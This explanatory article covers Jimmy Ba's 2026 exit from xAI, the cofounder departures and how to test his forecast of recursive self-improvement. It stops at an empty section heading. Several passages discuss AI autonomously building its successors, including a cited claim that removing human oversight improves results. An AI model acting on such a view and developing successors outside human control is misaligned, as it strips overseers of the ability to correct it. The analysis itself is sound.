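# Jimmy Ba's February 2026 exit from xAI and his forecast of recursive self-improvement

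## Jimmy Ba, xAI and the idea of AI that improves itself

Jimmy Ba is a computer scientist and one of the twelve founders of xAI, the AI company Elon Musk launched in 2023. On 10 February 2026, Ba announced on X, Musk's social network, that he was leaving the company. In his farewell post, he predicted that recursive self-improvement loops would "likely go live" within the next twelve months, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026).

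Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. In the months after Ba's post, the phrase moved from specialist debate into ordinary news. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, described a race between companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to automate AI research, and a fear among the people doing it that progress would soon "accelerate violently". The Associated Press, in *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), wrote of AI models teaching themselves to be more efficient and capable. That description is roughly right, but it omits the recursive step, in which a better system becomes better at making the next one.

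### Training, compute and loops

To make an AI model, developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. These values are random at first, so the output is gibberish. A training program then gives the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word missing, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more examples an enormous number of times to produce a trained model.

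All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Experiments take compute too, since researchers usually test a new training method by training a model with it. A "frontier lab" is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable models.

Suppose an engineer gives an AI model the program that trains a small neural network and asks for a faster version. The model proposes a change, such as a different step size. A computer runs the changed program and times how long the network takes to reach a fixed score. The change stays only if the time drops. The model then proposes another change to the current version, creating a loop in which AI repeatedly tries to improve an AI system.

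This example isn't recursive yet. The small network trains faster, but the model that makes the proposals stays the same. Recursion starts when engineers, or the AI itself, use the improved program to train the next proposing model, and that model is better at finding improvements. A company could run thousands of the simpler loops without ever reaching recursion.

### Ba's research before xAI

Ba studied at the University of Toronto, and his personal web page lists an undergraduate degree from 2011, a master's from 2014 and then a doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Facebook Research profiled him in the third year of his doctorate and described his aim as finding learning procedures beyond back-propagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter contributes to the error. The Vector Institute, a Canadian nonprofit for AI research, announced him as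 a new faculty member who would spend a year at MIT and then become an assistant professor at Toronto in 2018. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funded his chair, describes his long-term goal in its profile *Jimmy Ba* as building "general problem-solving machines with human-like efficiency and adaptability".

His best-known work, *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), came before any of those posts. It presented a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, named after "adaptive moment estimation". Kingma and Ba flipped a coin over a video call to decide whose name went first on the paper. Metz and McBride reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (2023) that it had 95,460 citations by July 2023, more than any other paper in artificial intelligence.

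### What a gradient is, and what Adam does with it

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter. Each number gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if that parameter went up a little. Someone walking downhill in thick fog can't see the bottom of the valley but can choose the next step from the slope underfoot. The simplest training method, gradient descent, multiplies each number in the gradient by a fixed step size and moves the matching parameter downhill by that amount.

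Two things make this difficult. To save compute, the training program estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy, and the estimate from the next batch may point the other way. One parameter may also have gradients a thousand times larger than another's, so a step size that suits the first hardly moves the second.

Adam deals with both by keeping two running averages for every parameter. Write $g_t$ for the parameter's gradient at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ for its value. Then

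$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The first average, $m$, tracks the gradient's recent direction, and the second, $v$, tracks its recent size, regardless of sign. The method divides $m$ by the square root of $v$ and multiplies the result by a step size $\alpha$. Kingma and Ba suggested $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$; $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero. Without the correction, they would be too small early on (after one step, $m$ is only a tenth of the gradient), so the method divides them by $1-\beta^t$ to restore them to the right size.

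In an example with two parameters, the first has a gradient of 2 at every step. Its average gradient and the square root of its average squared gradient are both 2, so their ratio is 1 and the parameter moves by the full 0.001 each time. The second parameter's gradient alternates between 2 and −2. Its average squared gradient is the same, but its average gradient ends up alternating between about 0.105 and −0.105, so the parameter moves by only about 0.00005 each time, a nineteenth as far. Adam therefore takes full steps when the gradients are consistent and tiny ones when they keep changing sign. If both gradients were a hundred times larger, the steps would be practically the same, which solves the problem of scale.

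Ba wrote in his farewell post that he was leaving "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a pun on Adam. A gradient shows which way to step next, and Adam more or less recalibrates gradients.

### Adam as a specimen of AI research

Adam also matters to the forecast because it is the kind of advance that a self-improving AI would have to find. It is short, about a dozen lines of pseudocode, and draws heavily on earlier work. Kingma and Ba presented it as combining the strengths of AdaGrad, which works well when most gradients are zero, and RMSProp, which works well when the target shifts during training.

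The case for Adam rested largely on experiments. Kingma and Ba offered a mathematical analysis, but it covers only convex problems, roughly those with a single valley, and training neural networks is not convex. They also trained several types of network with Adam and with rival methods and compared the training curves. Adam did best on networks with several fully connected layers. On image-recognition networks, it did only slightly better than gradient descent with momentum, an older method. One competitor, which also estimated curvature, took five to ten times as long per step as Adam.

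So an AI system could in principle have found Adam with a loop like the one above, which recombines known parts, trains some small networks and keeps the version that learns fastest. But *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still presents Adam as a general-purpose optimizer, eleven years on, and recommends a variant of it, AdamW, to people who want better results on new data. Adam has held its place for that long while many people looked for something better, which suggests that improvements of that size are rare. It also took time and wide use to learn how good Adam was, and a loop that judges each idea by one quick test can't gather that kind of evidence.

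Ba's other widely used contribution is layer normalization, which he published with Jamie Ryan Kiros and Hinton in 2016. It rescales the signals inside each layer of a network so that their average and spread stay steady, which makes training more stable. The language models behind modern chatbots normally use it or a close variant. Like Adam, it is a small, general-purpose change to how networks learn that benefits nearly every later model.

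### An early loop: models that write instructions for models

Ba also co-wrote *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), which is closer to the subject of his forecast. The paper addresses a task that people then did by hand, which was finding the wording of an instruction, or prompt, that gets the best results from a language model. Small differences in wording could change the results a good deal, and nobody could tell in advance which wording would work best.

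Their system, Automatic Prompt Engineer, used a language model to do the search. For each task, the researchers gave the model five inputs with their correct outputs and asked what instruction could have produced them. The model wrote fifty candidates by default. The system then gave each candidate to a model as its instruction, counted the correct answers and kept the candidates that scored best. Optionally, the language model then wrote variations on those candidates, and the system scored them the same way.

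The instructions from this process matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 short language tasks. The average of the middle half of their scores was 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human-written instructions. This was a notable result for 2022, and the search ran without human involvement once the examples and scoring rule were in place.

Zhou and colleagues found, though, that the candidate instructions improved over the first rounds and levelled off after about three, while the best instruction tended to stay the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the first large batch, so they left the repeated rounds off by default.

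The other concerns the famous prompt "Let's think step by step". Earlier in 2022, a different group of researchers had discovered that adding it raised a model's score on a set of arithmetic problems by 61 points, from 17.7 to 78.7. Zhou and colleagues used their system to look for a better phrase, starting from reasoning that the human-written one had produced and requiring the new one to begin with "Let's" as well. The system found a longer variant, which asks the model to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer" and raised the score by about three more points, to 82.0.

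The system was not recursive either. It improved the instructions but did not change the model's parameters, so the model was no better at writing candidate instructions by the end. The paper is a small, clear example of a loop that can work well and still stop early.

### xAI

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, with the stated mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". Four months earlier he had joined a public call to pause the training of powerful AI models. The company's website listed twelve men, including Musk, and Metz and McBride noted that most of them had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind. Two of them, Guodong Zhang and Ba, came from the University of Toronto. Ba, who was among the best-known names on the list, took leave from his professorship.

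xAI's main product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Users can reach the chatbot from inside X, which merged with xAI in March 2025. Ba led research and safety at xAI, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), so he was close to the work he later made a forecast about.

On 2 February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, Reuters reported in *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Musk presented the merger as a step towards data centres in orbit, where satellites would run advanced AI. Nolan also recorded a simpler explanation from sceptics, who said that xAI needed huge sums for chips, electricity and buildings, and that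 SpaceX could help pay for them.

The sceptics' reading matters for Ba's forecast because an AI that designs experiments still needs computing power to run them. The Decoder observed that xAI had "a ton of compute" in early 2026, whatever else it lacked.

When Ba posted his farewell, the company was still called xAI and had belonged to SpaceX for eight days. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October, Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026).

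## The departure: what Ba wrote and what reporters established

Ba posted his farewell late on Tuesday 10 February 2026, US time. It was already the 11th in Europe, so both dates appear in reports. The post is short and mostly thanks people. The forecast that made it famous is one sentence near the end.

### The post, line by line

Ba began by saying it was his last day. He then described xAI's mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can harness, from that of a planet to that of a star and then a galaxy.

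Ba then thanked Musk and wrote that he was "so proud" of the team and would "continue to stay close as a friend", as quoted in eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. The Daily Beast quoted the next lines, in which he thanked his colleagues "for the grind together" and called the people and camaraderie "the real treasures at this place".

Ba then looked ahead to "100x productivity", which, if meant literally, is a hundred days' work done in one. He did not say whose productivity he meant, or at what kind of work. His next sentence was about recursive self-improvement loops going live within twelve months. He did not define his terms, give evidence or name a company. The Decoder interpreted the sentence as a comment on "promising prospects at xAI", but Ba did not make that connection himself.

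After the forecast, Ba wrote about recalibrating his gradient "on the big picture", which is the closest thing in the post to a reason for leaving. It suggests that he wanted to step back and choose a new direction, but he didn't say whether anything was wrong with the old one. He ended by predicting an "insane" 2026, which he thought would probably be the busiest and "most consequential" year for humanity's future.

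Ba's post named no danger, asked nobody to slow down and did not criticise xAI. Its tone is closer to excitement, and The Decoder treated the forecast as good news. Some coverage presented his exit and forecast as a warning, understandably, since he had led safety at xAI and left while predicting that AI would soon improve itself. The post doesn't show that he was unworried, because "consequential" can describe a disaster as well as a triumph.

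Ba's politeness is weak evidence about how he felt. Business Insider's *Here are the key xAI figures who have departed* (2026) collected the farewell messages of two cofounders and eight other employees who left at about the same time, and nearly all of them are warm. Tony Wu, the cofounder who announced his exit just before Ba, thanked Musk for "the ride of a lifetime". Another departing employee praised xAI's "wartime mentality". The exception was Vahid Kazemi, a member of the technical staff, who wrote that all AI labs were "building the exact same thing, and it's boring". Kazemi's message shows that departing employees could complain in public, but few people do so when leaving a company, particularly if they own part of it.

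### A job that had become smaller

Reports from February describe Ba as a very senior figure. Besides leading research and safety, he oversaw "enterprise initiatives", meaning selling xAI's products to other companies, according to Arbiterz's *Sixth xAI Co-Founder Exits Company Following Internal Tensions*. He reported to Musk.

Those descriptions probably fit Ba's job at its largest better than the job he left. Business Insider wrote that he had "previously" overseen xAI's AI tutors, who write, label and grade examples for training Grok. It reported that Diego Pasini took over the tutor team in September 2025, and that Wu and Guodong Zhang took over some of Ba's other duties late that year.

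Two organisation charts from The Information, a technology news site, fit this account. In *xAI*, last updated on 23 November 2025, Wayt (2025) listed Wu and Zhang among the company's most important people and noted that Musk had promoted both that year. In *SpaceX and xAI*, updated on 27 February, Wayt (2026) showed Pasini, a "young Musk protege", in charge of the tutors. The charts make it unlikely that Business Insider got the direction of the change wrong, though they don't explain why Ba lost the work.

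Ba may have quit because Musk sidelined him, but that can't be a general explanation of the exits, because the people who gained from the change also left. Wu, who had begun reporting directly to Musk in 2025 and led the work on reasoning, resigned the day before Ba. Zhang took on an even bigger role after they had gone, then left about a month later.

### Why he left

Ba has not publicly explained his exit beyond the post. Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk’s xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) noted that neither he nor Wu had given a reason, and that Ba had not immediately replied to a request for comment. Nolan, writing the next morning, called the exact reasons "unclear". The other explanations come from Musk's account, anonymous testimony and some guesswork.

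According to Musk, the company had outgrown its structure. He wrote on X that xAI had reorganised "to improve speed of execution" and that this "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He also told an all-staff meeting that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Leadership Shakeup Deepens at xAI as Two Co Founders Exit*, which took the remarks from The New York Times.

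This is an on-the-record statement from the person in charge, but, as eWeek pointed out, Musk did not specify which departures were voluntary. He also did not name Ba among the people the company had parted with. Wu had written "I resigned from xAI today", whereas Ba wrote only that it was his last day. Reuters and most other outlets called Ba's departure a resignation too, and it probably was, though his wording would also fit if he had been asked to leave.

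The order of events doesn't settle why Ba left. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) presented the reorganisation as following the two exits, while Musk said it led to at least some of them. Bloomberg dated the staff meeting to Wednesday 11 February, but Business Insider dated it to Tuesday, and the Financial Times also reported a call between Musk and the staff on Tuesday. Tuesday seems more likely, since Musk later posted the meeting on X and Bloomberg may have used the date of that post. If so, the meeting took place on the day Ba left, and planning for a reorganisation on that scale must have begun before he posted anything.

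In the reorganisation, Musk divided xAI into four core areas, all of them products or projects: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. Research and safety, the two areas that Nolan listed as Ba's, are not among them. Each of the four could include research, so this doesn't prove that Musk abolished Ba's job, but it is a small sign that the new structure had less room for someone whose job was research in general.

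The Financial Times gave the most specific account of Ba's exit. According to Reuters' summary of that account, he resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models, as Musk pushed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Daily Beast reported that the Financial Times' anonymous sources also said xAI's leaders had overpromised to Musk. Nolan, citing the same newspaper, wrote that xAI's "companions", chatbots with personalities, had attracted less use than the company expected, which frustrated Musk.

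Anonymous sources can have grudges, and Reuters relayed the report without confirming it, but other reporting is consistent with it. Il Sole 24 Ore recalled that the Wall Street Journal had described tensions between some xAI executives and Musk's closest advisers in September 2025, months before Ba left. The tutor team changed hands that same month. In *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, Wayt described a pattern across Musk's companies in which people leave because he fires them or makes them miserable enough to quit, and wrote that this "seems to have been the case again". This is the judgement of a reporter who covers the company, and it doesn't establish why Ba left.

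Former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge had a different complaint. Field (2026) covered the departures there in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relayed the former employees' account. One said many people had grown disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company", and added that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model.

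Such people had plenty to object to. In late 2025, users had flooded X with sexual images of real people that Grok had generated without their consent, and governments in several countries had begun asking questions. But the former employees were describing the mood among staff, and their account is hard to apply to Ba because he was the cofounder responsible for safety. If there was no safety work at xAI, he may have been overruled, or he may have been part of the problem. Their account does not show which, and nothing Ba has published links his exit to safety.

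Money is the most speculative of the explanations. eWeek expected more founders to leave and cash in their shares after the merger with SpaceX. The idea has some basis, since the merger had turned a stake in xAI into a stake in a company that planned to go public as early as June, at a value that Business Insider put at up to $1.5 trillion. A founder who already owned his shares outright had less reason to stay, while one who still had to earn some of them would have lost those by leaving. Without knowing Ba's terms, an outsider can't tell whether money gave him more reason to leave or to stay, and eWeek gave no evidence that it influenced him at all.

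Of these, the Financial Times's account deserves the most weight, because it is specifically about Ba and fits other reporters' findings that his job had shrunk. It is also compatible with Musk's version. Musk may well have reorganised the company because he was unhappy with its models, and Ba, having already lost part of his job, may well have taken that as the moment to leave. How much of the departure was Ba's own choice remains unknown.

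### All eleven cofounders

News reports in February differed on whether half or more than half of the founders had left. Both descriptions were accurate, because six of the twelve had left, but Business Insider excluded Musk and counted six of eleven.

The first to leave was Kyle Kosic, an engineer who returned to his former employer, OpenAI. Fortune (2024) found from his LinkedIn profile that he had left in April; Nolan's date of mid-2024 is roughly when the move became public. Business Insider dated Wu's exit to 9 February and Wayt dated it to early on the 10th, because late evening in California is already the next day in New York. The American reports agree that Wu left before Ba, although Il Sole 24 Ore put Ba's exit first.

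The remaining five left within seven weeks of Ba. Zhang announced his exit on 12 March, and the same day Musk wrote that "xAI was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. By 16 March, nine of the eleven co-founders had gone, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported that the last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, left before the end of the month.

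| Cofounder | Left xAI | Role, reason or next step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | April 2024 | Returned to OpenAI | Fortune |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Formerly an engineer at Google | Nolan |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm | Nolan |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Left after learning he had Lyme disease | Il Sole 24 Ore |
| Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | Led work on reasoning | Business Insider |
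| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Led research and safety | Nolan |
| Toby Pohlen | By mid-March 2026 | Had a bigger role after February's reorganisation | Fortune |
| Zihang Dai | By mid-March 2026 | Later cofounded Epochal | Fortune |
| Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 | Oversaw image generation; later cofounded Epochal | Bloomberg |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Led pretraining; later cofounded Epochal | The Next Web |
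| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | Musk's "right-hand operator" | The Next Web |

Four cofounders left in the 21 months from April 2024 to January 2026, and then seven more left in under seven weeks, starting in February. The merger came a week before the first of those seven left. The timing suggests that the merger and the reorganisation mattered, but it can't show which of the two did, or whether both only intensified an older dispute.

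The exits in March also look less voluntary than Ba's. Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026) relayed the Financial Times' report that Musk had pushed out more cofounders because he was dissatisfied with the coding division. "Fixers" he had brought in from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI let several employees go after judging their work. The Financial Times had described Ba's exit a month earlier as a resignation after tensions, and Reuters' summary did not mention anyone forcing him out.

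A month after Ba left, Musk, one of xAI's twelve founders, said the company had not been "built right." He was referring to the company as a whole, though the remark is sometimes taken to be about Ba, who had helped build it. Fortune noted that Musk compared rebuilding xAI to an earlier rebuilding at Tesla.

Ba's exit is less remarkable than it seemed on the day, because every other cofounder left too. The known reasons include an illness, a job at a rival and a new investment firm. Ba would probably have left anyway, so his departure is poor evidence that he had secretly learned something extraordinary about AI, though his farewell post alone might suggest it.

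### What Ba has done since

When Ba left xAI in February 2026, it was unclear whether a rival had hired him or what he would do next. By early December, no reliable account of his work since then had appeared.

The later work of three of his former colleagues has been easier to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* that Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched Epochal in November, with the aim the title describes. Ba is not one of the founders. The company's first product, Time Portal, lets an AI agent browse the web as it was at a past date, so the agent can make a forecast without seeing the outcome and the agent's developers can check the answer against what happened.

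Ba may have returned to the University of Toronto, or may never have formally left it. He took leave from the university when he joined xAI in 2023, and professors on leave normally keep their posts. The Decoder wrote that he "previously" served as an assistant professor there, which suggests that the job had ended but could mean only that he was no longer teaching. It is not clear whether his leave was still running in February 2026 or whether he has taken up the post again.

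## What the forecast claims and how to tell whether it came true

Ba predicted that recursive self-improvement loops would "likely go live" in the next "12mo". He left most of those terms undefined, so anyone who defines them after the year ends can choose meanings that make the forecast right or wrong. It is safer to set out the possible meanings beforehand, with a test for each.

### What the words leave open

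The most definite part of the forecast is its twelve-month deadline, which falls on 10 or 11 February 2027, depending on the time zone. But a company could start a self-improvement loop in January 2027 and not reveal it until the summer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, predicted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the automation of AI research would take place "almost entirely behind closed doors". Evidence that comes out after the deadline should therefore count if it concerns events before the deadline.

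"Go live" is harder to interpret. Software goes live when its developers put it into regular use, but Ba could also have meant the first time anyone gets such a loop to work, which is much easier to achieve. Automatic Prompt Engineer, the system Ba helped to create in 2022, already ran a loop in which AI improved the instructions for AI. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, uses a different standard. His forecast, which *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes, concerns an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A company could own such a system and never use it that way, so Clark's event could happen without anything going live. Ball doubted that there would be a single recognisable event.

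The plural "loops" could mean many small loops inside one company or one large loop at each of several companies, and Ba didn't say how much of AI development a loop has to cover. He didn't name a company, so a loop at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would count as well as one at xAI. "Self" doesn't have to mean that one model rewrites its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, for a process in which AI improves AI development. Ba's "100x productivity" is a separate claim, and either could come true without the other.

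### Four readings, from weakest to strongest

The readings in this table are for testing the forecast. Ba did not choose among them and may have meant something in between.

| Reading | What goes in | What the AI does | What comes out | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted development | A current model, the company's code and the researchers' goals | Writes code, runs experiments and analyses results | Work that goes into the next model | Choose goals, judge results and decide what to train |
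| 2. Partial closed loop | One component, such as training code, with an automatic score | Proposes a change, tests it, keeps what works and repeats for many rounds | A better version of that component | Choose the component, write the scoring rule and decide whether to use the result |
| 3. Measured acceleration | A company's whole research effort | Part of the research, in any form | Faster progress from one model to the next | Possibly a great deal, as long as the pace rises |
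| 4. Autonomous succession | A request for a better model, and compute | Designs, trains and tests its successor | A better model that can do the same again | Supply money, chips and electricity, and perhaps oversight |

The forecast of **assisted development** comes true if a frontier lab shows that AI did much of the technical work on a new model, and that the new model then did the same for the next. Proof that people still wrote nearly all the code and ran nearly all the experiments would refute it. The "research intern" in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) fits this category because it carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

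On this reading, the forecast may already have been true. In the month of Ba's post, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself, according to *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* in the newsletter Transformer. Ba probably meant more than this, since predicting that something will go live implies that it isn't live yet.

**A partial closed loop** must run for many rounds without a person taking part in each one. Anthropic describes a small example in *When AI builds itself*. Whenever it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The model tries one change after another, as a partial closed loop requires, but this is a test of the model, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup.

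For this reading to come true, a company would have to run such a loop as a regular part of developing its models and use the results to train a later model. Without that last step, the loop would be running but not recursive. The reading fails if, by the deadline, such loops exist only as demonstrations, or if a person has to approve every round. A company's silence would not refute it, since such a loop could run for months without outsiders knowing.

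**Measured acceleration** concerns the pace of progress, however a company achieves it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a demanding version. AI would have to bring about a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company would have to sustain that pace for several months.

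A smaller speed-up would also satisfy this reading, provided someone with access to a company's internal data could separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff. Counting lines of code is not enough. OpenAI itself cautions that such figures are easy to collect but that how they relate to the pace of research is uncertain. Casual impressions are no better. Ball compares the public to a bystander who may not notice much difference between one Bugatti passing at 200 miles per hour and another at 300.

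A careful measurement that found no speed-up at the leading labs would count against the reading, but a speed-up could take time to appear. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. A loop that started in December 2026 might therefore produce no measurable speed-up by February 2027.

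**Autonomous succession** is the strongest reading, and the hard part of testing it is deciding which human contributions are "essential". Signing the electricity contract contributes to a new model but not to the research, whereas deciding which experimental results to trust contributes to both. One practical test is to remove the researchers and see whether the next model is just as good. Severin Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, sets a higher bar. In its "full automation phase", removing human oversight makes the results better.

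In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, says people still did two jobs in mid-2026: choosing which part of the code the AI should improve, and checking whether its work was any good. On this reading, the forecast comes true if a company documents a better model that it developed without needing people for either job. It fails if every frontier lab still depends on people for at least one of them in February 2027.

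The order only roughly reflects strength. A company could speed up a lot with people involved in every round, and an AI could in principle build its successor alone but more slowly than people would. Ba's wording seems closest to the partial closed loop, since engineers talk about loops going live and probably wouldn't use the plural for one system that replaces a whole laboratory. But his remark about the "most consequential" year for humanity's future suggests something bigger, so we can't tell from his wording which he meant.

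### When the same event counts for one author and not for another

Published definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) differ about as much as the four readings do. By early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing most of the company's code. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, told TIME that RSI "in the broadest sense" was already "a present phenomenon", according to Transformer. Yang told Schlak that the same practice was not yet genuine RSI. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in 2026, "We are not there yet". Hubinger and his employer needn't disagree about any fact, because he was using the term for something like assisted development and the company was using it for autonomous succession.

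OpenAI's use of the term has shifted too. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* equated recursive self-improvement with "fully automated AI R&D". The framework's test is looser, accepting either a superhuman AI researcher or the fivefold speed-up, which could happen with people still at work. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called researchers' use of AI tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* discussed finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop", which makes little sense if the loop is fully automated by definition. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework by August, so references to its threshold are clearer if they name the version.

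Researchers outside the companies' policy teams tend to argue about whether the system making the improvements gets better itself. In neural architecture search, for example, a program tries out many designs for a neural network and keeps the best. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list this technique among the weak forms of recursive improvement that are "arguably already at play". It also counts as weak RSI in Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts. Strong RSI in that classification requires an improvement in the ability to improve, and the paper finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of RSI, so each cycle's gains must add to the capacity for further gains. By that standard, a search program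 that finds better networks but never gets better at searching would not count as RSI at all.

How much people still do in a loop is a separate question from whether its gains feed back into it. Anthropic's speed test needs nobody in each round, but it doesn't make the next round's model smarter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats the whole research operation, including its human researchers, as the system that improves itself. By that definition, a laboratory full of people could be recursive if better models helped them build better models faster.

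Some uses of "recursive self-improvement" have little to do with AI research. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), which appeared two weeks before Ba's post, applied the phrase to models that keep learning after their training ends. A chatbot that learned from its users would qualify even if it never changed its own training code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes "local improvement", a correction that lasts for one session, from "persistent system adaptation", a lasting update, and "recursive development", a change to the procedures that produce and judge later updates. The chatbot would fall under persistent system adaptation. Ba, who had spent his career on how networks learn, may have expected that kind of improvement too, but nothing in his sentence indicates it.

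### Scoring a forecast that says "likely"

Even with the event fixed, "likely" is not a number. In ordinary use it means more than half, which could be 55% or 90%. A common way to score a forecast with a number is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If "likely" means 70%, the score is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the loops go live in time and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if they don't. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

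Ba's score would depend heavily on the probability he chose. At 90%, he would score 0.01 for a hit and 0.81 for a miss. At 55%, he would score about 0.20 for a hit and 0.30 for a miss, both close to the 0.25 that a 50% guess always gets. Because the error is squared, exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. One who says 90% to sound more impressive can expect 0.25, no better than a 50% guess.

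The probability also depends on which reading of the forecast is meant. A person could reasonably give assisted development 95%, a partial closed loop 70% and autonomous succession 5%. Ba expressed his probability in one word and didn't define the event, so anyone who scores his forecast has to choose both the number and the definition for him.

A single result would be little evidence of his judgement anyway. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, which takes many forecasts to check. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses three in ten such forecasts, so a miss would not discredit him. A hit would be only weak evidence of skill, because it is just 1.4 times as probable if Ba's "likely" events happen 70% of the time as it is if they happen half the time.

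Even ten forecasts would not help much in judging a forecaster's accuracy. Someone whose forecasts come true 70% of the time has about a 92% chance of getting between five and nine of the ten right, but someone whose forecasts come true half the time still has about a 62% chance. With a hundred independent forecasts, the two are easy to tell apart, because the first will nearly always get at least 60 right and the second rarely will.

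## Theory: when a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

Ba's forecast rests on an old idea. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in 1965, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

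Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because every machine in a series can design a better one, as he required, without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 115, 117.5 and 118.75, and none reaches 120. Automatic Prompt Engineer behaved rather like this, levelling off after about three rounds.

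Good's argument also requires that each improvement make the next one easy enough to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, writing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop runs short of something it needs.

### The growth model

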